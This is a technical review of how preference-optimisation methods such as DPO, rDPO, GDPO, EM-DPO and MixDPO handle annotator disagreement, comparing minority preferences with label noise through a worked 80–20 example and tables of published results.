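Suppose response A is brief and response B is detailed. If 80% of people always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, and each person votes once, A gets 80% of the labels. A would get the same share if everyone preferred it and 20% of the labels flipped at random. Collecting more anonymous votes wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

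### What happens to the 20%

The table shows what several methods would learn from these labels with unlimited data. The last column gives the odds that the optimal policy writes A rather than B when β = 0.1 and the reference policy is equally likely to write either.

| Method | Learned support for A | Odds of writing A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 80% | 1 million to 1 |
| cDPO with ε = 0.2 | 68% | 1,900 to 1 |
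| rDPO or UDPO with ε = 0.2 | 100% | No limit |
| Reversing labels that a reward model contradicts | 100% | No limit |
| Dawid–Skene labels | 100% | No limit |

rDPO and UDPO subtract the flips they assume, and no support for B remains. Relabelling removes it too, because the reward model contradicts every label for B. Label smoothing leaves B with 32% support, more than its share of the votes, but only because it weakens every preference.

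Methods based on agreement also rate people who prefer B as unreliable. Suppose half of the pairs offer a brief and a detailed response, and everyone agrees about the other half. Annotators who like detail then match the majority on half the pairs, as they would by clicking at random. A Dawid–Skene model without ties would give their votes no weight, even on the pairs where they agree with everyone else. If every pair divided the groups, the model would estimate that these annotators are always wrong and count their votes for B as evidence for A.

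RGPO's weights add to the effect. A 4–1 vote among equally reliable annotators gives a pair a weight of 0.64. If the four have a reliability of 1 and the dissenter has 0.5, the weight rises to 0.73, so the contested pair counts for more.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators with the same 80–20 split. Each of 500 items received five labels, some of them random, and the two groups held opposite views on some items. As the share of these divisive items grew, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three related models became less accurate about the minority's views but stayed accurate about the majority's.

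NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group, and it recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' care correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older model. But NUTMEG needs each annotator's group as input, and it assumes that everyone in a group shares one view. The minority data are also sparse, because about a third of items have no minority annotator when five annotators are chosen at random for each item.

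### How DPO magnifies a majority

Plain DPO keeps the 80–20 split in its predictions but not in the answers it writes. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of people prefer response y to the alternative, the optimal policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the 4-to-1 odds in the labels become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, so the model writes B about 0.0001% of the time.

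This happens even though the DPO loss fits the votes exactly. At the loss's minimum, the margin is log 4 = 1.39, which implies an 80% preference for A. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a difference in log-ratios of 13.9, which makes the odds of A over the other response about a million times higher than under the reference model. Training usually stops well before this point.

The method that Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning, uses two constants in place of β. One, α, controls how varied the output is, and the other, still called β, controls how closely the model follows the reference policy. The optimal policy becomes

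π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

Setting α = 1 restores the 4-to-1 odds if the reference policy is neutral. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds are still 4^5, or about 1,000 to 1. In tests on Mistral 7B trained with HH-RLHF, raising α made the output more varied and reduced quality less than sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature did. The best results came from values of α between ordinary DPO and full proportionality.

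*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also aims to match the spread of preferences, but only for prompts that have no single correct answer. This restriction is important because matching an 80–20 split on a question of fact would mean giving the wrong answer one time in five.

### The case for suppressing minority labels

Magnifying the majority preference helps when most minority labels are mistakes, because it works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, where much of the disagreement between raters may be random.

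*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, makes the fullest argument that training should discount minority labels, whether they reflect errors or unusual tastes. In one example, 18 of 25 people preferred one of two pictures of "a human girl who used to be a cat", but the dataset's only label favoured the other. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels removed about half of DPO's improvement to Stable Diffusion 1.5, as measured by ImageReward, a model that scores images.

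Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares the current model with running averages of its earlier versions. For each pair it computes c, which is high when these versions contradict the label, and s, the variance in how strongly they favour the chosen image. The pair's weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + k × c × s),

where k is a constant. The method also asks for larger margins on labels that look like majority labels. The table shows ImageReward scores on validation prompts.

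| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| rDPO | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen images | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| DPO on majority-vote labels | 0.32 | – |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The majority-vote labels combined the original human label with labels from four scoring models, including ImageReward itself, but Adaptive-DPO still scored higher. Its advantage over DPO was much smaller on SDXL, the larger model. On the smaller model, plain DPO was a weak baseline, since fine-tuning on the chosen images did better.

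These results are stronger evidence for suppressing errors than for suppressing tastes. Random flips imitate mistakes, and the scoring models apply one general taste, so their scores can't show whether people with different tastes are worse off. The paper describes c and s as measures of confidence and stability among annotators, but the "annotators" are versions of one model, and no person judged a pair twice. The score is the product of c and s, so a label that every version contradicts equally strongly has s = 0 and keeps its full weight. The method therefore doesn't reliably target firm minority labels, but when it does reduce their weight, the effect can be large. In the 80–20 example, halving the weight of the labels for B raises the learned support for A to 89%, and raises the odds of A over B in the optimal policy from a million to one to a billion to one.

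### The case for keeping them

How much annotator disagreement to keep depends on the question. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as counting a name in a document, to judgements that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. They would resolve disagreement about facts and preserve it where beliefs matter, while removing careless errors in both cases. Forcing agreement on a subjective question can produce labels that few people accept. They describe a study of television violence that achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

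Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, built a DPO method for such questions. They took survey answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, had GPT-3.5 write a response expressing each opinion, and created preference pairs in proportion to each country's views. During DPO training, margins rose on pairs that favoured the most common opinion but were negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the least common one.

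A model that predicts the 80–20 split exactly has a margin of 1.39 on every label for A and −1.39 on every label for B, so negative margins alone do not show that DPO learned the wrong proportions. The distribution of opinions in the model's output is better evidence. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between that distribution and the survey answers, where 0 means the two are identical.

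| Model and country | Fine-tuning only | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia 2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia 2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved both models away from the survey answers, more than doubling Pythia's distance from them. Yao and colleagues' method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), moved both models closer.

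GDPO makes the model state an opinion before it writes the response. One part of the loss trains the model to state opinions in the proportions found in the survey. The other applies DPO to responses that follow a given opinion. In the 80–20 example, the model would state a preference for brevity 80% of the time. The votes for B would affect only answers that follow a stated preference for detail, so the two groups' labels would no longer conflict.

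The first part of the loss is mainly what matches the distribution of the model's opinions to the survey. Training with only the second part brought them little closer. GDPO therefore depends on knowing both the opinions and how common they are, which ordinary preference data don't record. It also worked on Amazon film reviews, where star ratings served as the opinions. Each group needs its own model, and if some of the recorded opinions are careless answers, GDPO will reproduce those too.

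### Telling dissent from error

Asking annotators the same question twice provides evidence that is unavailable from comparing different annotators' answers. The table covers pairs like A and B, on which a large pool of annotators splits 80–20.

| Annotator | Agrees with another annotator | Agrees with own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A | 80% | 100% |
| Always prefers B | 20% | 100% |
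| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |

Measuring reliability by agreement with others makes the annotator who clicks at random look more reliable than the one who always wants detail. Measuring self-consistency instead gives the two annotators with firm preferences similar ratings and the random one a lower rating.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about how robots should act, weights each participant by their consistency. Every participant answers the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice. For simple two-way choices, 20 repeats would be enough for a rough screen. A cut-off of 15 matching answers would pass about 2% of people who click at random and 86% of people who make a random slip on 10% of their judgements. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only seven or eight comparisons each on average, too few to rate each person's consistency.

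Even on clear pairs, a consistency check can miss unreliable annotators. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading it will pass, and so will someone who remembers their earlier answers or consistently misreads the question. Removing inconsistent annotators can itself change the majority view, as the 18.6% finding of Ghafouri and colleagues suggests.

Keeping consistent dissenters in the dataset doesn't protect their preference if a majority vote then decides each label. Even with full weight, the 20% minority loses to the 80% majority on every pair. The labels also have to stay linked to the people who gave them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that a second label from the same person is enough for an approximate correction that moves DPO towards the average reward across user types.

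### What a third option reveals

Richer comparisons can help even if each person answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one choice between two options per person cannot identify hidden groups, however many people take part. Their counterexample is two equal groups with opposite tastes, whose combined answers split 50–50 on every comparison.

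If a response C of medium length is added to the 80–20 example, people who like brevity rank the responses A, C, B, and people who like detail rank them B, C, A. The same 80–20 split between A and B would also arise in a population where everyone prefers A but 40% click at random, which flips 20% of two-way choices.

| Choice offered | Two firm groups | One group with random clicks |
|---|---|---|
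| A or B | 80% A, 20% B | 80% A, 20% B |
| A, B or C | 80% A, 20% B, 0% C | 73% A, 13% B, 13% C |

The medium response distinguishes the two cases because nobody in the firm groups likes it best, while random clicks fall on it as often as on B. This works only if we know how mistakes are spread across the options. If careless annotators who missed A always chose B, the two populations would still look the same.

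The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, applies to choices among three or more options. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the logistic model, and that the responses vary enough in those features. People's tastes must also be unrelated to the prompts and responses they see, which is doubtful when users write their own prompts.

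Two-way choices can also reveal individual tastes, but each person has to make at least as many varied comparisons as the reward has features. That is feasible for a few features such as length and tone, but not for the thousands of dimensions in a language model's internal representation.

### Training a model for each hidden group

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which starts with several copies of the model, one for each assumed group of annotators, and alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, based on the group's size and how well the group's model predicts all of that annotator's labels. It then trains each group's model with DPO, weighting each annotator's labels by the annotator's probability of belonging to that group, and updates the group sizes.

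Suppose the model for the larger group, estimated at 80% of annotators, gives A a 90% chance of winning, while the model for the other 20% gives B a 90% chance. An annotator who chooses B once has a 69% chance of belonging to the smaller group, since (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69. If the annotator chooses B three times out of three, the chance rises to 99.5%. A single dissenting label could therefore be a mistake, but three are unlikely to be.

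The researchers tested the third option on simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. The table shows how accurately the best model in each set predicted each type's preferences.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
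| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved accuracy for the two opposed types, but it remained far below what is possible when the types are known. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since choosing one response from three gives two pairwise preferences instead of one.

A second test simulated users from four countries, each making 32 two-way choices on survey questions. Compared with plain DPO, EM-DPO raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 for Pakistan. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

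When a developer can deploy only one model, a further procedure combines the group models to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own best model. Training repeatedly measures each group's regret and gives more weight to the groups with the highest regret. The largest regret fell from 3.18 under plain DPO to 1.73 on the survey data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data.

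Minimising the worst regret does not preserve the population's proportions. If both groups in the 80–20 example care equally about length, the model with the smallest worst regret writes A and B equally often, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the minority cares twice as much as the majority, the model writes B two-thirds of the time.

### Letting preference strength vary

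People can also agree on which response is better but differ in how much it matters to them. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, represent this by replacing DPO's constant β with a range of values. If d is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

MixDPO loss = −log(average of σ(βd) over the distribution of β).

Training fits the distribution, either log-normal or gamma, together with the language model. A high β represents a person whose choices follow the rewards closely, and a β near zero represents someone who chooses almost at random.

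Because β is always positive, MixDPO cannot represent two groups that rank the same responses in opposite orders. It can also fit disagreement as indifference. Its log-normal and gamma distributions exclude β = 0 but can come close to it. If 40% of people had β = 0 and the rest shared one positive value, the probability of a label would be 0.2 + 0.6σ(βd), which is exactly UDPO's likelihood with a flip rate of 20%. The 80–20 votes would then fit a population in which 40% of people are indifferent and everyone else strongly prefers A. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

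The table shows each trained model's win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo on 425 test examples per dataset.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

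Only Pythia's gains on PRISM and the gamma version's losses on HH-RLHF were statistically significant. These losses of 11 and 17 points contradict the paper's statement that the method preserves overall performance. The log-normal version is safer on this evidence, and it takes only 2% longer to train than DPO.

On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the average preference margin when every demographic group counted equally. Equal weighting matters here because, under plain DPO, education groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a related gap in another dataset, where reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a separate round of recruitment, so education may not be the cause. Demographic groups are also a poor substitute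 for groups with shared preferences. If 80% of every age group prefers A, a method could raise the average margin for every age group while ignoring everyone who prefers B.

### A mix of answers or an answer for each user

A single model can keep a range of preferences without giving each user the answer they want. The table shows how often users in the 80–20 example would get their preferred response. In every row except the last, the model has no information about who is asking.

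| Model | Users who prefer A | Users who prefer B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Writes A 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Writes A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Writes what each user prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a model writes brief and detailed answers in proportion to how many people prefer each, the average user is worse off than if it always wrote brief ones (A), because most of the detailed answers go to people who wanted brief ones. Proportional output makes more sense when variety is useful, as when a model simulates survey respondents or a user wants several suggestions. It also keeps minority opinions from disappearing entirely from the model's output.

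DPO can favour a compromise that few users strongly want. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against either, so DPO ranks it first.

To test whether a model gives a mix of answers, Yao and colleagues compared its stated opinions with survey data, and Slocum and colleagues measured the variety of its text. The evidence on serving individual users is mostly about predicting their choices. PEBS predicted ratings more accurately but can't represent a preference for B over A, BA-DPO leaves individual leanings out of the trained model, and ComPO improved answers for communities rather than individuals.

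EM-DPO comes closest to providing a separate model for each type of user, but it was tested on simulated users, with the best model picked for each known group. In practice, a developer would have to infer a new user's group from a few choices. A user who prefers detailed answers would get brief ones until their choices gave enough evidence of that preference.
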